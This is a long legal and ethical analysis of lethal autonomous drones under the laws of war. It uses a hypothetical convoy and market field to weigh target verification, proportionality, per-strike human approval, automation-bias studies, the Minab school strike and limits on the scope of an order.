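Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis without specifying who or what must perform it. He would therefore judge a weapon by whether it applies the rules as well as possible, even if no human could apply them that well. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, took a similar position in 2019, saying that "there is nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system" and that human control can be a useful means of following the law but is not an end in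 itself.

Jensen is right that Article 57 does not expressly require a person to examine each target. But the negotiators of the 1970s were arguing about which people its duties covered. Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry them out. British doctrine now extends them to anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, down to a single soldier who opens fire. The negotiators had little reason to ask whether a machine could perform these duties, so their silence is weak evidence for either side.

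Jensen also relies on an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot attacks a position in bad weather without seeing the target clearly. The pilot never gathers intelligence or does a legal analysis, and depends on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance. The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who verifies the target. But a targeting cell that included a lawyer had already reviewed that particular target, while no one has reviewed the trucks that the thirty drones will find, so the example does not show that an attack can go ahead without anyone verifying the target.

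Jensen's argument also permits only autonomous weapons that can apply distinction and proportionality, and can cancel an attack when new evidence makes it unlawful. The thirty drones compare vehicles with a profile and cannot weigh the military value of destroying a truck against the harm to people beside it. Wherever civilians may be near a target, people would have to make that judgment, even if the law does not in principle require a person to make it.

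### Verifying one particular truck

Sari agrees with Jensen that machines may do some legal work, but argues that nobody can finish it at launch. Armed forces verify targets in stages, just as they select them. Sari divides the duty of verification into four parts:

- gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings;
- assessing how reliable that information is;
- deciding whether the object is legally a military objective;
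- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier steps were about, which Sari calls individuation.

At midnight the commander can decide that army trucks are military objectives, but cannot pick out individual trucks because there is no particular truck to consider yet. The drones will have to do that, along with some of the information gathering.

How much this matters depends on what the weapon detects. A Harpy detects hostile radar emissions, and those emissions are what make something a target for it, so the machine adds little judgement of its own. Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250, a guided bomb that learns what targets look like. Such a weapon uses visual features as a proxy for the legal category, so its verification is only as good as those features. The thirty drones have the same weakness, since the farm truck resembles an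 army truck.

Sari's claim that verification concerns individual objects has good support. Danish and Norwegian military manuals do not allow an attacker to rely on an approved target list without current intelligence. In 2009, appeals judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The judges, ruling in the case of Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević, required distinctions to be made case by case. The order reported from Bakhmut, to destroy anything in an area, would fail that test unless someone had established that everything there was a lawful target.

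States differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari reports that Norway requires it to be more likely than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". A match by the thirty drones is a military vehicle 98% of the time in the convoy field and 67% of the time in the market field. Judged only by that average, the market field would pass Norway's threshold, but a one-in-three chance of error is hard to call reasonable certainty. Sari thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Reaching the threshold is still not enough if the attacker could feasibly have checked further.

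#### A dilemma for the ICRC

Sari's analysis leads to a strong objection to the ICRC's position. If only people may verify targets, and nobody can verify a particular truck before a drone finds it, then no autonomous weapon can ever be used lawfully. Neither the ICRC nor most governments accept that conclusion, so they would have to accept that a machine may perform at least part of the verification.

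The ICRC could reply that people can sometimes, in effect, verify every possible target beforehand. If a navy has established that only enemy warships in a stretch of sea could match its weapon's profile, the weapon still has to find a particular ship, but it cannot find a wrong one. This answers the objection where civilians are absent, which is also where the ICRC would mainly allow such weapons, but not in a field with farm traffic.

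#### When checking is feasible

Sari also holds that, other things being equal, the duty to do everything feasible requires human involvement if people could verify a target with more confidence than the machine. Sari makes an exception where the delay would sacrifice so much military advantage that the loss clearly outweighs the protection.

In six hours, the drones find about 28 matches in the convoy field and about five in the market field. With a working radio link, one operator could usually look at each match before the strike. Several trucks arriving together might be too many to check at once, but a drone can follow a truck for a few minutes. Article 57 therefore probably requires a person to check most of these strikes, though it has no general rule that a person must approve every strike.

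If the enemy jams the link, such checks are no longer feasible with these drones. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. This seems right, because otherwise an army could avoid the duty by buying weapons that make the precautions impossible. But the argument applies only if the commander had another practical way to stop the vehicles.

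### Midnight, one o'clock and five o'clock

At midnight the commander knows the usual traffic and has no sign that it will change. If the whole operation counts as one attack, the expected loss of 27 army vehicles and half a civilian vehicle looks proportionate, and the launch is probably lawful if the commander has no feasible way to check further. If each strike counts as a separate attack, whether the launch is lawful depends on when the assessment has to be complete. The ICRC's standard rules out the launch because ordinary civilian traffic could trigger strikes. Sari's standard allows it if the drones, or people in contact with them, can complete the remaining checks for each vehicle.

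By one o'clock, 25 of the 30 army vehicles have entered the field. Shelling then begins in a nearby town, and 60 cars and farm trucks full of refugees start to cross. On average the drones would strike 0.05 × 60 = 3 of the refugees' vehicles and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 of the remaining army vehicles, so two in five of these strikes would hit refugees.

The commander has to weigh only the gain and harm still to come, because the army keeps the benefit of its earlier strikes whether or not the drones continue. The average for the whole night is therefore misleading. Only about one strike in nine would be wrong, which a commander who treats the night as one attack might find acceptable. Whether the night counts as one attack or several, the commander must suspend the attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

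One question is who the reason to cancel an attack must become apparent to. A commander who has stopped monitoring the attack will not learn about the refugees. The ICRC holds that attackers must keep collecting information during an attack as far as feasible. Otherwise they could escape the duty to cancel by not looking.

If the link is jammed, nobody can recall the drones, and the refugees depend on whatever stop conditions the order contains. Civilians often flee from shelling, so if the commander had reason to expect shelling near the town, the order should have provided for refugees.

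The refugees also affect whether strikes on real army trucks are lawful. If families are walking beside a truck, the strike needs a proportionality assessment that these drones cannot make. The rule on area bombing may also become relevant. Protocol I does not define a concentration of civilians, but the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons does, and its definition includes columns of refugees.

At five o'clock the crew of an army truck stops, leaves its rifles in the cab and stands beside the road with raised hands. Article 41 of Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as having clearly expressed an intention to surrender. This protection applies whatever the size of the attack. An assessment at midnight could not have covered the surrender, because the soldiers were still lawful targets then.

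The drones target vehicles, however, and the truck does not become civilian when its crew surrenders. Destroying it might still bring an advantage if the enemy could recover it. Whether a drone may still strike the truck is an awkward legal question, because Article 41 forbids making the crew the object of attack, while the proportionality rule mentions only civilians. A commander who saw the crew's raised hands and let a drone strike the truck anyway would have trouble arguing that the crew was not part of the target.

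Programming the drones to recognise surrender would be difficult. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France interpret a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may also look much like one about to fire it. Testers could more easily check a cruder rule, such as sparing any stopped vehicle with people standing outside. That rule would protect a surrendering crew, but also some soldiers who are not surrendering, such as those changing a tyre.

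### Which duties the commander can meet at midnight

The table applies the duties to the drones in the convoy field. The rule numbers refer to the ICRC's study of customary law.

| Duty | Protocol I | Customary rule | Can the commander meet it at midnight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn civilians if circumstances permit | Article 57(2)(c) | 20 | Yes |
| Choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | Partly, since the harm depends on what the drones find |
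| Verify the target | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | For the category, yes. For each vehicle, only if nothing civilian could match the profile |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 and 18 | Only if the commander can foresee who will be near each strike |
| Choose the least dangerous of several similar targets | Article 57(3) | 21 | No, since the drones have not found the targets yet |
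| Take constant care | Article 57(1) | 15 | No, this duty continues all night |
| Cancel or suspend an unlawful attack | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 | No, but the commander can keep a link open and set stop conditions |
| Spare people who surrender | Article 41 | 47 | No, but the order can include a rule for it |

Sari sees three ways to meet the duties that remain after activation. The drones can send their sensor data to a person for assessment, which takes time and needs a communications link. They can make the assessment themselves, but Sari finds almost universal agreement that current AI cannot make the value judgements that proportionality requires. Or they can break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which avoids those judgements but makes the weapon less useful.

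The commander would lose little by breaking off the attack in the convoy field on the night of the refugees. By one o'clock the drones would already have destroyed about 22 army vehicles, and they would miss only four or five more. In the market field, where nine in ten vehicles are civilian, they might hardly strike at all. To avoid civilians, the drones would also have to recognise them, and they mistake one civilian vehicle in twenty for a military one.

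## Whether a person should approve each strike

Article 57 probably obliges the commander to have a person check most of the drones' matches in the convoy field while the radio link works, but it contains no general rule that a person must approve each strike. Supporters of such a rule therefore rely mostly on moral arguments and on what machines can't do, while opponents mostly cite conditions in combat. Both sides also assume things about how well a person approving strikes would catch the machine's mistakes, and researchers have only recently started to test this on soldiers.

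### Who answers for a wrong strike

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). Applied to the thirty drones, it has four premises:

1. An army may kill people in war only if someone can fairly take the blame for wrongful deaths.
2. The programmers cannot fairly take the blame if they disclosed the drones' weaknesses and could not predict which vehicles the drones would strike.
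3. The commander cannot fairly take it either, because the order did not determine which vehicles the drones would strike.
4. Blaming the drones makes no sense, since nobody can punish them.

If all four are true, nobody can be held responsible for the harm to the farmer whose van the drones destroy, and the army should not use the drones. Philosophers call this absence of a responsible person the responsibility gap. Per-strike approval seems to close the gap, because an operator who approves the strike on the van has chosen that strike.

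Sparrow had more independent machines in mind, and the third premise is weak for weapons like these drones. The commander chose the drones, the field and the six hours. In the market field, a commander who knows the traffic expects 1.8 wrong strikes a night, and it seems fair to blame someone who gives the order anyway. Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, treats the weapon as a tool and the person who uses it for a war crime as the criminal. For malfunctions, Cottier would also allow blaming the designers, manufacturers and programmers, and ultimately the state that used the weapon.

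A gap in responsibility remains for errors nobody could reasonably have expected. If the testers sampled local vehicles carefully and still missed a rare farm truck, perhaps nobody deserves blame when the drones hit it. But a pilot who bombs a house on good intelligence that turns out to be wrong may not deserve blame either. Sparrow could reply that the pilot at least has to explain the decision, but so does the commander. Bo (2025), a lawyer, disputes that such gaps are inevitable in war, with or without AI.

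#### Does the law leave these deaths unpunished?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes the argument in legal terms. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact. Jamming makes prosecution even harder, because only what people did before launch then counts towards liability, and it may be impossible to find out afterwards what the drone detected.

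Command responsibility doesn't resolve Castellanos-Jankiewicz's worry. The doctrine makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a drone can't commit one because it has no intent. If a captain sends out the drones without criminal intent, the colonel isn't liable under the doctrine either, because the captain has committed no crime. Any liability therefore has to come from giving the order itself.

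Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, intent includes knowing that a consequence will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted this as virtual certainty. One night in the market field has an 84% chance of at least one wrong strike, which probably falls short. Over ten such nights the chance is 1 − 0.95³⁶⁰, or more than 99.99999%, so a commander who gives the order ten times knows that the strikes will hit civilian vehicles. A prosecutor would still have to prove the rest of the crime, for instance that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive compared with the loss of about four army vehicles a night. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted less than certainty in the case of Stanislav Galić, another Bosnian Serb general, holding that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

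The law also does not require the commander to have chosen a specific victim. Someone who deliberately shells a crowded market intends to attack the people there, even without knowing who they are. This weakens Castellanos-Jankiewicz's Zaporizhzhia example, in which the operators chose a petrol station in a city. If they knew that the station was a civilian object, sending a drone to blow up its tanks could be a crime whichever tank the drone selected.

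So the gap is real but narrower than Castellanos-Jankiewicz suggests. It covers deaths the commander could not foresee and, if the court requires certainty, deaths the commander foresaw only as a possibility. Per-strike approval would do little to close it. An operator who approves a strike on a van because the software labelled it an army truck does not intend to kill a farmer either. The army would have one more person to question, but probably nobody a court could convict. Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them, neither of which depends on approval.

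### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, object to machines deciding to kill even when they hit the right target. They argue that killing people respects their dignity only if a human has considered whether they should die. A machine can match a sensor reading to a profile, but it can't consider whether someone should die. Under a general tasking order, no human considers the particular targets either. On this view, the drones would violate the dignity of an army truck's crew, even though the crew are lawful targets.

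The usual reply to the dignity argument is that shells and mines don't deliberate either. An artillery crew that fires at a wood full of enemy soldiers has not considered any of them individually, and few people think this makes artillery immoral. Mines are a weaker precedent, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines. Defenders of the argument can also point out that the artillery crew considered a particular place and moment, while the drones' commander considered only a type of vehicle and a six-hour period.

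This defence leaves the first premise open to objection. If the premise requires someone to consider each victim, then artillery and most bombing are wrong by the same argument. A careful commander could satisfy it at midnight if considering the attack as a whole is enough. Armies have always killed soldiers for belonging to a category, and the law permits this.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, rejects the related claim that the decision to kill requires a combatant who suffers psychologically and risks sacrifice. Heller argues that such objections assume an idealised soldier who sees the world accurately and understands it rationally, whereas real soldiers often shoot at a muzzle flash.

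Approval would also provide little of the consideration that Asaro and Heyns want. The approver sees a warm rectangle on a road and decides whether it is an army truck, and may do so without thinking about the crew inside.

Another moral objection concerns scale. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that there are limits to how far people may systematise violence, and cites colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide as examples of systematic killing. The drone strikes are very far from genocide, but this objection explains better than the dignity argument why one order that leads to 27 strikes might be worse than one shell, since the order turns killing into a process that runs by itself. The objection supports limiting the size of that process at least as well as it supports requiring a person to approve each strike, because a person can approve strikes all night as a matter of routine.

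### Situations that nobody foresaw

General Philip Breedlove, a former NATO commander, told The Cipher Brief in 2024 that machines can have much better sensors than people but are bad at "seeing the bus full of school children about to roll by the target". Breedlove doesn't oppose these weapons, and points out that people choose the area and the targets and teach the machine what to recognise. However, those people may not have anticipated that a school bus would pass the target.

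The argument for approving each strike is that an order and its target profile cover only the situations somebody anticipated. Over six hours and 20 square kilometres, others are likely to come up, such as the refugees at one o'clock or the crew with raised hands at five. A person who looks at the scene may recognise a reason to hold fire that no rule mentions, but can act on it only if they look before the strike. On this argument, somebody should therefore look before every strike.

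One reply is that a cautious rule would cover many of these cases. Drones that break off an attack whenever they detect people on foot don't need to identify those people as refugees. But the rule depends on the drones' ability to detect people, and it covers only the situations its writers anticipated.

Approval will miss some unforeseen situations because the camera may not show the reason not to strike. A person watching from above can't tell that the truck is carrying prisoners. This is another objection to requiring approval, but it is no reason to ignore the situations that are visible.

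Where there is civilian traffic, requiring approval for each strike is safer than relying on a veto. If the operator is looking at another screen, or the link drops for a minute, a drone that needs approval holds its fire, while a drone subject to a veto strikes. The best argument that a veto would be enough is that an operator who saw a bus would intervene, but the operator can do so only while watching and connected. Navies use a veto on ships because holding fire is more dangerous when missiles are coming in.

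This argument seems better than the other two. It doesn't depend on a theory of dignity or criminal intent, and it gives the approver something useful to do.

### Jamming and speed

Opponents of per-strike approval usually begin with the problem of jamming. Approval needs a link between the drone and the approver, and in a war against a capable enemy the link will often fail. If drones must hold their fire whenever it does, they are useless exactly when the army needs them, and an enemy without this rule gains an advantage. Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits where they can go.

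The premises are sound, but they support a smaller exception than opponents want. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "last mile targeting", which AI can perform when a weapon loses contact with its operator, from systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement. If an operator has already picked a truck and the link fails during the final approach, the drone can finish the attack without choosing a target itself. Jamming is a good reason to allow that. Letting the drone look for a second truck is a much bigger step and needs a separate argument that the military gain justifies the extra risk.

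A rule that waived human approval whenever the link failed would also let the enemy control when a person checked the targets, by jamming the link. An army that disliked the checks would have little reason to buy better radios.

One argument against requiring a person to approve each strike is that swarms find and attack targets faster than people can review them. This is plainly correct for missile defence, where Cottier's report says the reaction time is too short for a person to approve each engagement and still defend the ship or base. In that case, the speed of the incoming missile limits the time for a decision. But an army truck doesn't become dangerous to the drones' own side within four seconds, and a drone that has found one can usually follow it while a person reviews the target.

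A better version of the argument is that many targets may arrive at once. One person can easily review the matches in the convoy field if they are spread over the night, but thirty army trucks may arrive together and leave ten minutes later. Combat between drones would also involve many targets and very little time.

In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux argues that policy should define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activation. As the two fields show, good choices before launch matter more than a hurried click, but they don't give anyone a way to learn that a bus is coming.

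### People also err

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

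In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) uses this story to argue that people should keep the decision to kill. Ramos writes that AI might have helped that day by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but that it should only inform the decision. In Ramos's view, machines calculate probabilities but don't judge. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but objects to them in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

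The event mostly supports the other side. Ramos, an experienced approver who was on the spot and had more context than any drone operator would have, approved a strike on friendly soldiers after relying on other people's reports, which all agreed. An approver who sees a drone's label, image and confidence score has the same problem, because all three come from one source.

The story supports Ramos on responsibility, since there was no doubt about who had made the decision. But a commander who sends out thirty drones can accept responsibility just as clearly. Ramos's distinction between open ocean and crowded streets is a reason for stricter rules in some places, but not for requiring approval everywhere.

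Human error is not enough reason to let machines act alone. Bo criticises the comparison of humans with autonomous weapons that are supposed to be far more accurate. It is also the wrong comparison for per-strike approval, where the choice is between the drones alone and the drones with a person who can stop them. A fallible approver still helps if their mistakes differ from the machine's, but not when both mistake the same farm truck for an army truck. If the approver stops four in five of the drones' wrong strikes, the drones wrongly hit 1% of civilian vehicles instead of 5%.

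The approver can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its combat system had correctly identified as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). The crew, under extreme stress, had rejected the identification. The drones' approver can only refuse strikes that they propose, so wrongly overruling them can make them miss army trucks but can't cause this kind of disaster.

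### Twenty seconds

Suppose thirty trucks enter the convoy field together and the drones send thirty requests to one approver within ten minutes. If the requests arrive evenly and the approver does nothing else, the approver has 20 seconds for each one. In that time the approver has to look at the vehicle and its surroundings, think about where the vehicle will be when the drone arrives, and decide.

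The army can give approvers more time by adding people. Six approvers would have two minutes for each request. It can also have the drones follow the trucks for longer, so that the same thirty requests arrive over half an hour and one approver has a minute for each. Neither would be possible in every battle, but having only 20 seconds per request is partly the result of decisions about staffing and tactics.

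Well-known press reports give a similar figure from a real war. *Black Box Warfare*, a 2026 article on Israeli soldiers and AI, repeats their claim that Israeli operators approved targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds during the war in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong about the speed, and cite later reporting that the controversy came from the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. Lavender is therefore poor evidence that approvers had only 20 seconds, though approvers who accept weak evidence may authorize the same strikes however long they take.

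In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks states to prevent life-and-death decisions from becoming automated in practice, and to require deliberate and informed decisions about the use of force. A rule that only required a person to click to approve each strike would not meet that standard.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good. Critics of human approval tend to worry about automation bias, which would lead the approver to authorize strikes without properly checking them.

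Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had been extensively tested.

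Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Among those given AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for people with some, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Harder rounds raised the rate by three or four percentage points.

This is only indirect evidence about the drones. Changing an answer is not a mistake if the advice is right. Participants also averaged just 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, on a task with two possible answers, so they were close to guessing and had good reason to take advice.

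Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were of similar age and had been to university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52% right.

In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice and the civilians in 9.0%. These figures understate the problem because the advice was right in about half of those trials. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. They also count about 45% of trials in each group as rejections of correct advice, but that figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include people who were already right and had nothing to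 change.

The results allow a rough estimate for the market field, where the drones propose about 1.8 wrong strikes a night. An approver as good as a cadet would independently make the same mistake as the drone in 23% of these cases. In another 8%, the approver would see a civilian vehicle but defer to the software. So 31% of the wrong strikes would go ahead, or about 0.6 a night (0.31 × 1.8). An approver as good as the civilians would let through 66% (48% + 18%), or about 1.2 a night.

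Aircraft silhouettes differ from thermal images of trucks, so the exact numbers are a poor guide here. But in both groups, more of the errors come from failing to recognise the vehicle than from deferring to the machine. An army that wants approval to work should probably first make sure that its approvers can identify vehicles and that the images are good enough.

*Black Box Warfare* tested people closer to the real job, in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a realistic replica of an AI system for choosing targets (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than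 when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a computer suggests. It is weaker evidence that their approvals are accurate, because a soldier who is reluctant to approve can still make the wrong decision. A reader of Schneier's blog also objects that the participants knew they were in a study. Someone approving strikes on the fourth night of an offensive may be less careful.

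None of these experiments reproduces the convoy field, where 98% of the requests are correct. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people showed more automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. An approver in the market field sees a mistake in every third request and so has a reason to stay alert, while an approver in the convoy field may see one mistake in fifty requests, after an hour of correct ones. Approvers are therefore likely to catch a larger share of the mistakes in the market field, where their approval also matters more.

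Even if every approval were correct, requiring approval would not limit total destruction. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often left targets alone because they could not find or strike them all. That restraint would disappear if people correctly approved 50 targets a day.

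### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Other estimates of the total go up to 175. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026) calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

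The Tomahawk strike matters here because it happened even though people remained in the process, although a Tomahawk sent to a chosen target is not an autonomous weapon. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven got information to senior commanders for a decision in minutes, rather than the hours or days it once took. They add that before 2026, an American corps using Maven with twenty people had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

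Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, the causes included flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, too much reliance on AI, and staff cuts at the office responsible for protecting civilians. A Malayalam-language report by the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) also lists old intelligence and errors in fast, AI-assisted targeting. Both headlines put more of the blame on AI than the articles' lists of causes do.

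Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September 2026 article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The denial is at least partly compatible with the press accounts, because Maven could have worked as designed on old data while the staff trusted the result too much.

The Pentagon's findings would help to settle this, but they were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence. That month members of Congress demanded the findings, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release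 findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). President Trump had publicly blamed Iran, but in September the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV cited officials involved in the investigation as saying that Washington knew within hours that its own forces were responsible (*Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab*, 2026).

So the public doesn't know whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only passed on an old entry. The public also doesn't know who approved the strike, how long they took, or whether they saw a recent picture.

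If the reported causes are right, Minab shows that approval is worth little when the approver and the machine rely on the same bad information. An officer who studied an outdated image for an hour would have seen the same thing as one who studied it for 20 seconds. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But the comparison with the thirty drones is limited, because a drone over the field sends a live picture, and a person who looked at a live picture of a school on a school day might well have seen children.

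### What changes when one order leads to many strikes

Wood and colleagues argue that objections to one kind of military AI don't automatically apply to another, and the same is true of different kinds of autonomous weapons. The dignity argument applies in full to a single Harpy, since nobody considers the particular radar crew it attacks. A hundred strikes would repeat that wrong but not add a new kind, unless the objection is to systematic killing. Jamming is a problem for any weapon that needs a link, although losing contact with a weapon that can strike nine more times is more dangerous than losing contact with one that can strike once.

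The responsibility gap shrinks as strikes accumulate. A single unexpected death may be nobody's fault, but a weapon's error rate becomes predictable over many strikes, and a commander who keeps giving the order can hardly claim to be surprised by its errors. Sparrow's argument is therefore more of a problem for a new weapon than for one that has been used many times.

The longer drones search on a single order, especially in a busy place, the more likely they are to meet something that nobody foresaw, which strengthens the case for having a person approve each strike. But when the drones find many targets at once, the approver has less time to check each one properly.

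Per-strike approval still seems right for the market field, where there are about five requests a night, a third of them wrong, and an approver would have plenty of time. If the link fails, the drones should finish an attack on a vehicle a person has already picked, and otherwise hold their fire. In the convoy field, approval is worth having when the trucks are spread out, but when thirty arrive in ten minutes, one approver would add little to what the commander already knew about the column. Approval would add even less at sea, with no civilian ships in the area.

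## Limits on the scope of an order, and the Geneva talks about them

Having a person approve each attack helps little when thirty trucks arrive in ten minutes, and is impossible when the enemy jams the link. The usual alternative is to limit in advance what one order can authorize. A commander has time to choose these limits carefully, and drones can follow most of them without a radio.

The experts in Geneva (the GGE on LAWS) listed limits of this kind in their draft of 18 December 2025. Under the draft, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" partly by restricting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person. People should also be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable or destroy itself.

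The list sets no numerical limits, so even a loose order can formally meet most of it. The commander who told the drones to stop all military vehicles in the valley until dawn restricted the types of target, the area and the duration, and the number of warheads limits the number of engagements. Another paragraph of the draft is stricter. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Under that paragraph, whether the order's limits are tight enough depends on the traffic in the valley.

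### Six limits in the market field

In the market field, which holds 4 military and 36 civilian vehicles, unrestrained drones make an average of 3.6 correct and 1.8 wrong strikes a night.

A cap on the number of engagements is the easiest limit to write and to program. With a cap of three strikes, the expected number of wrong strikes falls from 1.8 to about 1, but roughly a third of the strikes are still wrong because the cap does not improve the drones' ability to tell vehicles apart. The cap also prevents almost half of the army's correct strikes.

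A cap is more useful if the commander's estimate of the error rate is badly wrong. If every farmer drove the truck that the drones mistake for an army truck, drones without a cap could use up all thirty warheads, mostly on farmers. The cap would stop them after three. Because a cap mainly protects against a bad estimate, a commander might reasonably want one even in the convoy field, set well above the number of trucks expected.

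Limits on the area, by contrast, can reduce the share of wrong strikes. If 30 of the 36 civilian vehicles use one road and no military vehicle does, the commander can exclude that road. The drones then meet 4 military and 6 civilian vehicles, and make 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 correct strikes and 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 wrong ones. The share of wrong strikes falls from a third to about 8%, while the number of correct strikes stays the same.

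That result depends on the enemy staying off the road. If two of the four army vehicles use it, the drones make only 1.8 correct strikes, and about 14% of their strikes are wrong. If the enemy learns about the exclusion and all four vehicles use the road, all the remaining strikes are wrong. A commander would have to keep the boundary secret or change it often, but the enemy could still notice that trucks on the market road survive.

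Shortening the order lowers the share of wrong strikes only if it removes hours when civilian vehicles make up more of the traffic than usual. If traffic is spread evenly over the night, halving the duration halves both correct and wrong strikes, so the share stays the same. But if 30 of the civilian vehicles cross in the last two hours, on their way to market, while army vehicles come at a steady rate, an order that ends after four hours would produce an average of 2.4 correct strikes and 0.3 wrong ones, making about 11% of strikes wrong.

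The commander could also narrow the types of target, for example from military vehicles to tracked ones. Suppose that two of the four army vehicles have tracks, and that the narrower target profile cuts wrong strikes from 5% of civilian vehicles to 0.5%, since few farm vehicles look like tanks. The drones would make 1.8 correct strikes and 0.18 wrong ones, so 9% of their strikes would be wrong. The two army vehicles without tracks would be safe from the drones, but this is the only limit that makes the drones themselves less likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target.

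The rule against changing mission parameters doesn't reduce wrong strikes by itself, but the other limits depend on it. Suppose the excluded road covers one of the field's twenty square kilometres. If the drones find too few trucks and extend their search to the road, they change the search area only slightly but raise the expected number of wrong strikes from 0.3 back to 1.8. The December draft forbids only "significant" changes, which is a poor test if people measure significance by the size of the change. Its wording on learning is more sensible, and expressly mentions changes through real-time machine learning. A drone that adjusted its own target profile during the night would change the 5% the commander relied on.

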